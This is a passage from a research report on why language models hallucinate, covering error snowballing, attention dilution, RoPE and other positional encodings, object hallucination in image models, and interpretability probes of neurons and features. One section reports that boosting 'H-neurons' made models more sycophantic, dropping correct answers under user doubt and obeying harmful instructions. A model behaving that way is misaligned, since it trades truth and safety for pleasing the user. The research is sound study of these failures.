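Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions removed all the errors about senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10 percent for primes and 30 percent for flights. This is good evidence that answering too early caused most of the wrong answers. It is less clear how much the first word then caused the false explanation. Researchers could test this by supplying the first word of the answer, with "yes" in one copy of the prompt and "no" in another. If the model invented factors of 9677 only after "no", the early answer would be the cause.

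Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in longer answers. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a claim was unsupported 29 percent of the time when the previous claim was supported, and 1.71 times as often when the previous claim was unsupported. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.08. But neighbouring claims may both be wrong because they concern the same obscure detail. Limiting the comparison to answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims reduces this problem but does not remove it.

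The preprint's claim that bigger models are less reliable is misleading. On one set of questions, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose over the course of an answer from 11 to about 28 percent in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and from 63 to about 72 percent in the smallest model. The larger model's share grew by more, 153 percent compared with 14 percent, but was still far lower at the end.

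Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. After the first unsupported claim, a program used a stronger model's probabilities to make certain tokens less likely. In the best setting for each of six models, this reduced later unsupported claims by 35 to 74 percent. The method kept the average disagreement between the two models constant, which is meant to rule out a simple transfer of knowledge. But the choice of tokens still depended on the stronger model's information, so the improvement does not prove that the first unsupported claim caused the later ones.

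Zhang and colleagues occasionally saw GPT-4 correct its own mistake in the middle of an answer. Chakrabarti's results suggest that uncertainty is an unreliable warning sign once a series of mistakes has begun. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model generates several versions of a claim, was 28 to 34 percent lower for unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a series. Checking an answer in a separate conversation may work better, because the earlier mistake is no longer in the prompt.

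## Attention, positional encoding and long inputs

The right answer may be in the prompt but buried in a long report or a whole code repository. Surveys attribute errors on such inputs partly to attention and partly to positional encoding. A model that misses the relevant passage hallucinates only if it then guesses or falls back on wrong parametric knowledge instead of abstaining. There is much more evidence that models miss information in long inputs than that they invent statements as a result.

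### How attention becomes diluted

Attention uses three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. To process token i, the network compares its query with the key of each token j up to that point and computes a score, aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax then turns the scores into weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (exp(aᵢ₁) + exp(aᵢ₂) + … + exp(aᵢᵢ)).

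The result for token i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads, and a model has many layers.

Because the weights add up to one, every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points above n distractors, which all have the same score. Its weight is

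e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n),

or 0.96 with 1,000 distractors and 0.18 with 100,000. To get back to 0.96 with 100,000 distractors, the relevant token would need a lead of 14.6 points, because multiplying the distractors by 100 adds ln 100 = 4.6 to the lead required.

An attention weight of 0.18 on the relevant token may still be enough, since each distractor gets only 0.000008. If all the value vectors have the same length and the distractors' vectors point in random directions, the distractors mostly cancel out, and the relevant token contributes about 70 times as much as all of them combined. Dilution does more harm when the distractors resemble one another, as in a contract full of similar clauses. If their value vectors are identical, they add up instead of canceling and outweigh the relevant token by 0.82 to 0.18.

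*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) studies attention failures with a memory task that requires no world knowledge. The input is a series of instructions to write, ignore or read a bit (0 or 1). After "read", the model must repeat the bit that followed the latest "write", so the answer to "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read" is 1. Transformers trained on this simple task still made sporadic errors.

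The paper proves that even a small transformer can represent the solution, so the errors do not come from a lack of capacity. It also analyses two ways attention can fail. Ordinary attention becomes diluted if there is a limit on how sharply its scores can respond to the input. "Hard" attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token, avoids dilution, but it may not reliably pick the later of two "write" instructions because their positional signals can be too similar.

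The experiment is good evidence that a transformer can misread its input even when the content is neither rare nor ambiguous. But the model has to output a bit rather than abstain, so every failure becomes a false output. The idea that the same glitches cause hallucinations in ordinary text remains a hypothesis.

### What one layer can combine

Some questions require a model to combine two facts from its input. Suppose a prompt lists each employee's manager and each manager's office, then asks for the office of Ana's manager. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single attention layer must get some questions of this kind wrong if the lists are long enough. The layer reads both lists at once, so it has to extract information from the list of offices before it has identified Ana's manager. It therefore has to summarize the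 whole list, but it has limited room for the summary.

A list that assigns one of n offices to each of n managers can hold n log₂ n bits of information, or about 10,000 bits for 1,000 managers. An attention layer's capacity is roughly the number of heads times the entries per head times the bits per entry. Google's open model Gemma 7B has 16 heads per layer with 256 entries each, so at 16 bits per entry its capacity is about 65,000 bits per layer. A list of about 5,300 managers would exceed that.

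The most important assumption is that the model has only one layer. In a deeper model, an early layer can find Ana's manager and a later one can look up the office. A chatbot can also write down the manager's name before it looks for the office. For deeper models, the argument by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou assumes unproved conjectures in complexity theory and very large problems. Their theorem therefore does not explain why a model with dozens of layers might fail on a list of ten managers, or why it would name the wrong office instead of abstaining.

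### Left-to-right masking and position bias

The sum in the denominator of the attention formula stops at token i because most LLMs mask all later tokens. Without the mask, a model in pretraining could look up the token it was supposed to predict. Alansari and Luqman argue that this left-to-right reading makes models depend on local patterns and invent content when the input is ambiguous or incomplete.

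However, when a chatbot starts its answer, the mask hides none of the prompt, because all of it is to the left. The mask does restrict tokens inside the prompt, so if a document comes before the question, the network has to process the document without information about the question.

Masking also favours early tokens. If each of three tokens gives equal weight to itself and to every token before it, the third token's vector is an equal mixture of all three after one layer. After two layers, 61 percent of it comes from the first token, 28 percent from the second and 11 percent from the third, because the second and third tokens' vectors already contained information from the first.

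*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that masking increasingly favours early tokens in deeper layers, while positional encodings that reduce attention to distant tokens favour recent ones. Together, these biases could put tokens in the middle at a disadvantage.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) tested models on sets of documents in which only one document contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The models were most accurate when it was near the beginning or the end, and less accurate when it was in the middle. The documents were the same in each case, so position must have caused the difference. Those models are now old, and developers have since adapted both training and positional encoding to longer inputs. Llama 3, for example, has a context length of 128,000 tokens and uses a modified version of RoPE.

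Du, Tian and colleagues reported in 2025 that a longer input alone lowers a model's performance, even when the model retrieves the relevant information perfectly.

In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024) looked for position bias in attention scores. They trained models with 125 million parameters and gave them inputs made of one random token repeated, so that only position could affect the scores. With each of three positional encodings, average scores were higher for the nearest tokens and those at the start than for those in between. This resembles the pattern in *Lost in the Middle*, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the lower scores caused wrong answers.

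### Why a RoPE score depends on distance

RoPE divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It rotates the arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed speed, g. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If a query arrow and a key arrow start at an angle φ to each other, and RoPE rotates the first by i × g and the second by j × g, their dot product becomes

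|q| |k| cos(φ + (i − j)g).

Adding 1,000 to both positions leaves i − j unchanged, so the dot product stays the same. The score is the sum over all pairs, so it depends on the distance between the tokens, not their absolute positions.

Each pair rotates at its own speed. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual range as 1 radian per token for the fastest pair to about 1/10,000 for the slowest. Llama 3 lowers the slowest speed to about 1/500,000.

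Su and colleagues, who invented RoPE, argued that it makes attention decline with distance. To see why it might, take four pairs with speeds of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Let every arrow have length 1, and let the query and key arrows line up when the distance m is zero. The score is then

cos m + cos 0.1m + cos 0.01m + cos 0.001m.

It falls from 4 at distance 0 to 1.70 at distance 10, 1.56 at 100 and 1.13 at 1,000, as more pairs become misaligned.

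This decline depends on the arrows lining up at distance 0. If the key's arrows start out rotated so that they line up with the query's at distance 100, the score is 1.56 at distance 0 and 4 at distance 100. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key for which attention is strongest at that distance.

They also prove that when queries and keys are independent random vectors with Gaussian entries, the average score is zero at every distance. That alone is weak evidence against decay, because the average would also be zero if RoPE shrank every score with distance. But a rotated Gaussian vector has the same distribution as the original, so the spread of the scores does not shrink with distance. They also found no decay when they simulated random vectors.

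The vectors in a trained model are neither perfectly aligned nor random, so Barbero and colleagues examined Gemma 7B. The coordinate pairs that rotate slowest had much larger magnitudes than the rest and could therefore affect the attention scores most. A pair that rotates by 1/10,000 of a radian per token turns only 0.1 radians over 1,000 tokens, which lowers the cosine of an aligned pair by half a percent. But over 128,000 tokens it makes about two full turns, so a relevant token can get a low score because of its position.

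Barbero and colleagues prove that a version of this problem occurs in a head with a single rotation speed. If the input is long enough, the head cannot keep nearly all its attention on a target token at every position. They suggest this is why slower rotation helped Llama 3 with long inputs. Their work undermines the idea that RoPE makes attention fade steadily with distance, but it supports the broader concern that RoPE can misdirect attention in a very long input.

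### Text models trained with other encodings

Chen and colleagues trained new models with HoPE, a modified version of RoPE that does not rotate any pair of dimensions that would make less than one full turn over the training length. Those pairs then contribute the same amount at every distance.

The copying test used the 125-million-parameter models. Each input listed sequences averaging 12 tokens, then repeated the start of the middle one, and the model had to supply that sequence's last four tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models had trained on inputs of 512 tokens, so the tests with fewer than 60 sequences were within the training length. ALiBi is an encoding that subtracts more from an attention score as the distance between tokens increases, and KERPLE learns a similar adjustment during training.

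| Encoding | 30 sequences | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 77.6 | 55.8 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALiBi | 78.0 | 64.0 | 25.9 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| KERPLE | 80.2 | 74.0 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| HoPE | 84.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 32.4 | 30.6 |

At 50 sequences, the RoPE model copied correctly 9.4 percent of the time and the HoPE model 77 percent. The two models had the same training data, so a gap this large is strong evidence that the positional encoding can determine whether a small model uses information in its input. The gap does not depend on unfamiliar lengths, although all four models got worse beyond the training length.

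Another of their tests comes closer to measuring faithfulness. The prompt gave examples of a classification task, then some meaningless sentences, then a new item to classify. With 256 tokens of input, the RoPE model answered with one of the labels from the examples 98 percent of the time. With 1,280 tokens, it did so 7 percent of the time, and the HoPE model 56 percent. A model that answers with anything other than those labels is not following the prompt, but the test did not check whether the model chose the correct label when it did use one.

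Chen and colleagues also trained two models with 3 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens. The model with HoPE averaged 26.4 on eight standard benchmarks, and the model with RoPE averaged 24.2. The largest gain was from 31.3 to 38.5 on DROP, a test of questions about supplied passages. HoPE did slightly worse on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Most of these tests use prompts far shorter than the training length of 8,192 tokens, so the gains are not evidence of better performance on long inputs. The scores also do not distinguish invented answers from other mistakes.

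Barbero and colleagues made a similar change to 2-billion-parameter models by no longer rotating the slowest quarter of pairs. Perplexity fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on one set of text and from 6.4429 to 6.4422 on another. These gains are tiny, but the two teams' cutoffs are notably close. For models trained on inputs of about 8,000 tokens, one method stops rotating pairs that rotate slower than about 0.001 radians per token, and the other uses a cutoff of about 0.0008.

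Their explanations differ. Barbero and colleagues think the slow pairs carry information about meaning and that rotation disturbs this information. Chen and colleagues think shortcut learning is encouraged by pairs that make between half a turn and one full turn over the training length. When they stopped only those pairs from rotating, average copying accuracy rose from 23.8 to 38.3 percent. Stopping only the slower pairs barely helped, but stopping both groups raised accuracy to 60.2 percent.

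### Why RoPE can fail in two opposite ways

An analysis from September 2026 examines how RoPE can mislead attention in a long input. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, call one failure semantic reversal. In their example, a query about a country should give a higher score to "France" than to "chair", but at some distances the order reverses even though the words have not changed. They measure how often this happens as

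p = share of distances m at which D(m) < 0,

where D(m) is the score of the right token minus the score of the wrong one when both are at distance m.

In the opposite failure, called positional insensitivity, moving a token by one place changes its score too little for attention to distinguish neighbouring positions. This matters if, for example, a user asks for the entry immediately after a certain name in a list.

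Reducing one failure tends to worsen the other. Suppose the slow pairs give the right token a constant lead of 1 and a fast pair adds a fluctuation of size A, so the lead at distance m is D(m) = 1 + A cos m. With A = 0.5, the right token always scores higher, but moving one place changes the lead by at most 0.48. With A = 2, moving one place can change the lead by up to 1.92, which makes positions easier to distinguish, but the wrong token scores higher at a third of all distances.

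Wu and colleagues prove that this conflict gets worse as the input grows. Under certain conditions, once the input passes some length, a given comparison between two tokens must either reverse more often than a chosen rate or be less sensitive to position than a chosen level. The theorem covers one comparison in one attention head. It does not set a maximum input length for a whole model, because different heads can specialise in meaning or position.

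To see which failure matters in practice, they analysed two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in 49 settings from nine sources of long-input tests. Reasoning tasks tended to be more vulnerable to reversal, and tasks that required retrieving several items were more vulnerable to insensitivity. The task rankings for the two models had a correlation of 0.658. The rankings differed most on tasks that asked for the item next to another one, which were among the three most vulnerable to reversal in Qwen but ranked between 34th and 38th in Llama.

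The researchers then strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads, or stopped their rotation, without retraining the models. Accuracy rose in 63 percent of the settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65 percent for Llama, by up to 25. But these are the best results from several adjustments, measured on the same examples used to choose between them. If five useless adjustments each had an independent 50 percent chance of beating the original model, at least one would do so 97 percent of the time. It would be fairer to choose the adjustment using half of the examples and measure accuracy on the rest.

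The largest gains suggest that the encoding causes some errors in these 8-billion-parameter models, which are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. But the tests measured task accuracy, and a wrong answer could be an invented claim, a real item from the wrong part of the input, or an abstention.

### Invented objects in image descriptions

The most direct evidence about invented content comes from models that process both images and text. These models divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a token. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, uses a 24-by-24 grid of 576 image tokens. It numbers them row by row and places them before the user's question, so the top left of the image is farthest from the question.

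*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this order matters by training two versions of the model, one with the normal order and one that started at the bottom right. The researchers then pasted an object into different parts of an image and asked each model whether it was there. The normal model gave 1,013 correct answers with the object in the top left corner and more than 1,500 in each of several places in the lower half. The reversed model gave 1,091 in the bottom right corner and more than 1,400 in each of several places near the top.

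This is good evidence that token order affects which parts of an image a model uses, but weaker evidence that RoPE is responsible, because reversing the order also changes which patches the mask lets each patch attend to. Distance from the question does not explain the whole pattern. In the normal model, the bottom row is closest to the question but produced far fewer correct answers than the rows just above it. The object was also always present, so the wrong answers show the model missing a real object rather than inventing one.

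Xing and colleagues then trained a model that numbers the image patches in concentric squares from the edge to the centre. This reduces 576 position numbers to 12 and brings all but a few patches at the end of the bottom row closer to the question. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, the model averaged 86.5 percent accuracy, compared with 79.8 percent for ordinary LLaVA.

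The POPE comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the new layout. Xing and colleagues took the score for ordinary LLaVA from another team's paper. *MCA-LLaVA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 79.8 percent for the unmodified model with greedy decoding, but 86.0 percent with beam search, which compares several possible continuations. If both figures are right, changing the decoding method improves the score almost as much as the new layout does.

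CHAIR is a better measure of invention because it checks the objects in a model's image descriptions against those in the image. In long descriptions, Xing and colleagues' method reduced the share of captions with at least one invented object from 46.2 to 43.0 percent, without reducing the share of real objects mentioned. The test used 500 images, so the difference is 16 captions, which could easily be due to chance.

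Zhao and colleagues tried several other layouts. They preferred one that starts numbering at all four corners and counts horizontal and vertical steps towards the centre. The table gives their results in percent, including those for the concentric layout.

| Where numbering starts | Position numbers | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that were invented | Real objects mentioned |
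|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, row by row | 576 | 47.0 | 13.8 | 76.6 |
| Bottom right, row by row | 576 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 75.2 |
| Edge, in concentric squares | 12 | 43.0 | 11.5 | 80.4 |
| Four corners | 23 | 38.0 | 10.9 | 76.6 |
| Centre | 23 | 50.8 | 14.4 | 74.9 |
| Centre and four corners | 12 | 52.4 | 14.2 | 81.9 |

The four-corner layout reduced the share of captions with invented objects by 9 points, much more than the concentric layout did. Shorter distance cannot be the whole explanation, because the last two layouts also bring most patches closer to the question, yet they led to more captions with invented objects than the original order. Both successful layouts place the centre of the image closest to the question, which may help because photographs often have their main subject there. The benefit also depended on the model. The four-corner layout reduced the share from 44.0 to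 37.2 percent in a larger LLaVA model but only from 45.8 to 44.9 percent in InternVL-7B.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Far and Clearly*, attribute hallucinations to both RoPE and what they call attention collapse. Softmax attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, and a large share can end up on punctuation or patches of background. Their method changes the attention mask during generation, adding dummy positions that absorb some of the weight, which is then discarded. The weights on real tokens can therefore sum to less than one. Later tokens have fewer dummy positions, which also provides a signal about position. They report fewer hallucinations on image and video tests, but the method changes both the attention weights and the position signal, so the improvement does not show which problem caused the hallucinations.

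### The surveys' claim about positional encoding

Alansari and Luqman argue that positional signals deteriorate as inputs grow, so models misjudge which tokens belong together and may hallucinate. They discuss learned encodings and the original transformer's fixed encoding, but not RoPE, which is now more common in open models. HoPE's copying test supports the first part of their argument for small text models, because changing the encoding greatly changed how well the models used distant text. Wu and colleagues describe a way attention could favour the wrong token in models that use RoPE.

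There is little evidence from text for the last step, from misjudging tokens to inventing statements. The image experiments measure invention, but the layouts with shorter distances had opposite effects. Numbering image patches row by row also separates patches that are vertically adjacent, a problem that text does not have.

A direct test would be to train two text models that differ only in their positional encoding and ask them questions about long documents. Some documents would contain the answer near the beginning, in the middle or near the end, and others would not contain it. If the encoding causes hallucinations, the two models should differ in how often they give unsupported answers, not just in how often they find the correct answer.

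## Measurements inside the network

Researchers cannot tell from a wrong answer alone which of the model's calculations produced it. If they have access to the model's weights, they can investigate by recording its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Unlike the weights, which stay the same after training, activations differ for every prompt.

One method is to record the network's activations for many right and wrong answers, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

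The other method is to change the activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Only this method gives evidence of cause. Suppose dates are hard to recall, so answers that contain a year are often wrong. A probe might find a part of the network that responds to digits. Activity in that part would predict errors, but switching it off would not help the model remember dates. Interventions also need a comparison with random changes of the same size, because any large change can disrupt a model's output.

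### Features for known and unknown names

As a model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents it. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns are called features. Each one is a direction d, and its activation a measures how strongly it is present:

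x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where x is the list of numbers and b is a constant. The autoencoder's training penalises the number of active features, which encourages each one to represent something specific.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used this method on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Within each category, they scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. A feature active on 90 percent of known names and 5 percent of unknown ones would score 0.85. They then took each feature's lowest score across the four categories and chose the feature for which this was highest, so that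 it had to work for every kind of name. To find a feature for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction and selected in the same way.

In the smaller model, the known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations of the chat version of the model:

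x_new = x + αd.

In a test of 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, while strengthening the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. Strengthening the unknown-name feature could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. In one case, with the known-name feature strengthened, the model invented an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. It had declined the same question without the intervention.

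The added vector was large, about twice as long as the original, so if the two were at right angles, the result would point about 63 degrees away from the original direction. Ferrando and colleagues ran the same test with ten random features for comparison. They also edited the weights so that no layer could add anything in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The weight edit is better evidence that the model normally uses the feature, because it does not push the activations to an unnatural extreme.

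The features also affect recall. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, and these heads give more weight to known names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for known names. The effects on refusal were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers found the features with autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to refuse. This suggests that pretraining produces a familiarity signal and fine-tuning connects that signal to "I don't know". This would also explain why Kang and colleagues' model learned when to abstain only if its training data paired "I don't know" with unfamiliar questions.

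### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model, which used 30 million features, and traced how those features affected one another. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing activations in the original model.

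Given the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, the model continues with "Pickleball". When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replies that it has no definitive record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format seems to activate by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

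The same mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but cannot recall the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. The proposed sequence is:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
2. Karpathy's name activates some of the features for known names and answers, though more weakly than Jordan's does.
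3. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model does not have the answer.
4. The model has to name something, and its associations between Karpathy and deep learning favour a famous paper in that field.

The third step has the best support. When the researchers greatly weakened the known-name and known-answer features, the model eventually declined to name a paper. It also declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, until the researchers activated the known-answer features, and then it invented an answer. The last step is a plausible interpretation of the model's choice, but the researchers did not test it in the same way.

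If this explanation applies widely, models should invent answers most often when a name is common in the training text but the requested fact is rare. Kandpal and colleagues found that fame alone did not predict accuracy on such questions. This does not contradict the explanation, because a famous name could make a model guess instead of abstaining without making it more accurate.

Contrary to expectation, activating the unfamiliar-name features in Claude was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and the changes that did work were large compared with normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Karpathy example therefore shows that a familiar name can lead to an invented answer, but not how often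 this happens.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar asymmetry between refusing and inventing an answer. Among 32,768 features, one promoted the word "As", which opened the model's refusals. It found no equivalent feature for wrong answers, whose strongest features reflected the topic, phrasing and format. This fits the idea that a model invents an answer when nothing triggers a refusal, rather than through a separate mechanism for producing falsehoods. But a different set of features might include a marker of wrong answers that this one missed.

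### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim to have found specific neurons associated with hallucination. A neuron here is a single unit in a feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes each token separately after attention has combined information across tokens.

They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA ten times, and the researchers kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining. For every neuron j, they measured

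contribution = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖,

where hⱼ is the vector the neuron adds to the network's output, h is the whole output and the bars denote length. They then trained a classifier to recognise the contributions that accompany wrong answers, with a penalty that set the weights of most neurons to zero. The few with positive weights, fewer than one in a thousand, are the "H-neurons".

The table gives the percentage of answers that the classifiers labelled correctly, with the result for the same number of random neurons in brackets.

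| Model | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
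| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-neurons did better than random neurons in every case except one, Llama 3.1 8B on invented things.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons play a causal role by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow a false passage, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, and obey harmful instructions. The trend was not always steady. As the factor rose, Gemma 3 4B, for example, gave in to the user's doubts more often at first and then less often. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety.

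Most of these tests do not measure hallucination directly. A model that follows a false passage makes a factuality error but is faithful to its prompt, so strengthening the neurons could reduce faithfulness errors. The four tests also do not show that weakening the neurons would prevent the wrong TriviaQA answers that the researchers used to find those neurons.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and switched off the nine neurons it identified. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. It was 48.2 percent when they switched off random neurons from the same layers, and 49.0 percent when they doubled the activations of the nine neurons.

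Cavus and colleagues say this confirms that the neurons have a causal effect. But if the neurons caused wrong answers, one might expect accuracy to rise when they were switched off. The result is ambiguous because the scoring counted abstentions as incorrect. Switching off the neurons may have made the model abstain more, which would fit the over-compliance theory, or it may have damaged the model's general ability. The researchers did not test for general damage or report abstentions separately.

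They also found that, across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the method had not selected. When several neurons carry almost the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the others more or less arbitrarily. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the resulting lists shared, on average, only 45 to 69 percent of their combined neurons. The H-neurons are therefore better understood as samples from a wider pattern of activity than as a distinct hallucination mechanism.

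### Whether the neurons exist before fine-tuning

Gao and colleagues also applied their classifiers to the pretrained versions of the six models. The classifiers still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. In most models, fine-tuning changed the weights of the H-neurons less than those of other neurons. These results are good evidence that the signal exists before fine-tuning.

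The researchers present this finding as support for Kalai and colleagues' theory that hallucinations originate in pretraining. The support is limited, because in this part of the study they only measured the signal and did not change it. Kalai and colleagues' proof also does not depend on special neurons, since it derives errors from facts missing from the training text. An early signal of error fits equally well with the idea that pretrained models have information about their own uncertainty but have not learned to abstain.

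### What the detectors may be detecting

Questions that a model always gets right are probably about more common facts than questions it always gets wrong. A classifier trained on the two groups could therefore learn to detect unfamiliar subjects or weak recall instead of falsehood. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A classifier that relies on these states might detect an invented birthday but miss a popular misconception that the model recalls easily, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory.

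A detector that works on one kind of question may also fail on another. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on each of six subjects in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in the network.

Their labels make that conclusion too broad. The "hallucinations" included mistakes in classifying the sentiment of financial statements, judging moral questions and spotting vulnerable code, most of which would not count under this report's definition. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions and found better transfer in some directions. A classifier trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions from web searches, but one trained on biomedical questions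 had an AUROC of 0.626 on TriviaQA. Detectors can therefore pick up something that different factual errors share, although how much they pick up depends on the training questions.

### Attention heads that favour memory or the prompt

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied what determines whether a model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training. They gave GPT-2 and Pythia models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and measured how often the models then named London as the capital instead of Warsaw. This depended strongly on how often the country and the false capital each appeared in the training text.

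They then identified attention heads that raised the score of either the remembered answer or the one in the prompt. Scaling a single head's output could make a model give the prompt's answer up to 88 percent of the time. The weights and the prompt stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that individual heads can influence whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt.

Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used path patching to search for such heads. In the basic form of this technique, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and measure how the scores of the possible answers change. Jin and colleagues ranked heads by their effect and disabled those that worked against the desired source. Disabling "memory heads" makes a model rely more on the prompt, and disabling "context heads" makes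 it rely more on its parametric knowledge.

Later work suggests that this division is too simple. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same component can contribute to both sources. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the combined effect of several interventions is not simply the sum of their separate effects. A head that favours London after one short sentence might favour Warsaw after a longer passage, so an intervention that works on one type of prompt may fail on another.

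*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports that it is easier to make a model copy an answer from the prompt than to make it recall one. This makes sense, because recall works only if the network has learned the answer and can retrieve it.

Conflicts can also exist entirely within a model's weights if its training text contained contradictory claims. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined such conflicts using synthetic biographies. Its most effective intervention on selected attention heads succeeded 83.9 percent of the time in Qwen3-4B and 99.4 percent in OPT-2.7B. Of the work on attention heads, these experiments bear most directly on the surveys' claim that contradictory sources cause hallucination, but disagreements in real training text are far messier.

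A head that favours the prompt contributes to a factuality error when the prompt is false and prevents one when the prompt corrects an outdated memory, so it is not in itself a cause of hallucination. These heads help explain how a model chooses between two answers, but not how it could identify the true one.

### Which proposed causes these studies reach

The studies of familiar names help most to explain errors about rare facts. A signal that responds to the name rather than the requested fact could explain why a model answers instead of abstaining when it lacks the fact. Fine-tuning on unknown facts might then do harm by teaching the model to answer even when this signal is weak. None of these studies tested that effect of fine-tuning directly, for example by measuring the known-name and unknown-name features before and after it.

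These experiments reveal little about other causes of hallucination. A model may recall imitative falsehoods and outdated facts as easily as true and current ones, so a familiarity signal would not flag them. The work on attention heads used short statements and does not show why models miss information in long documents. None of these experiments traced a social stereotype or an ambiguous question through the network to a false answer.

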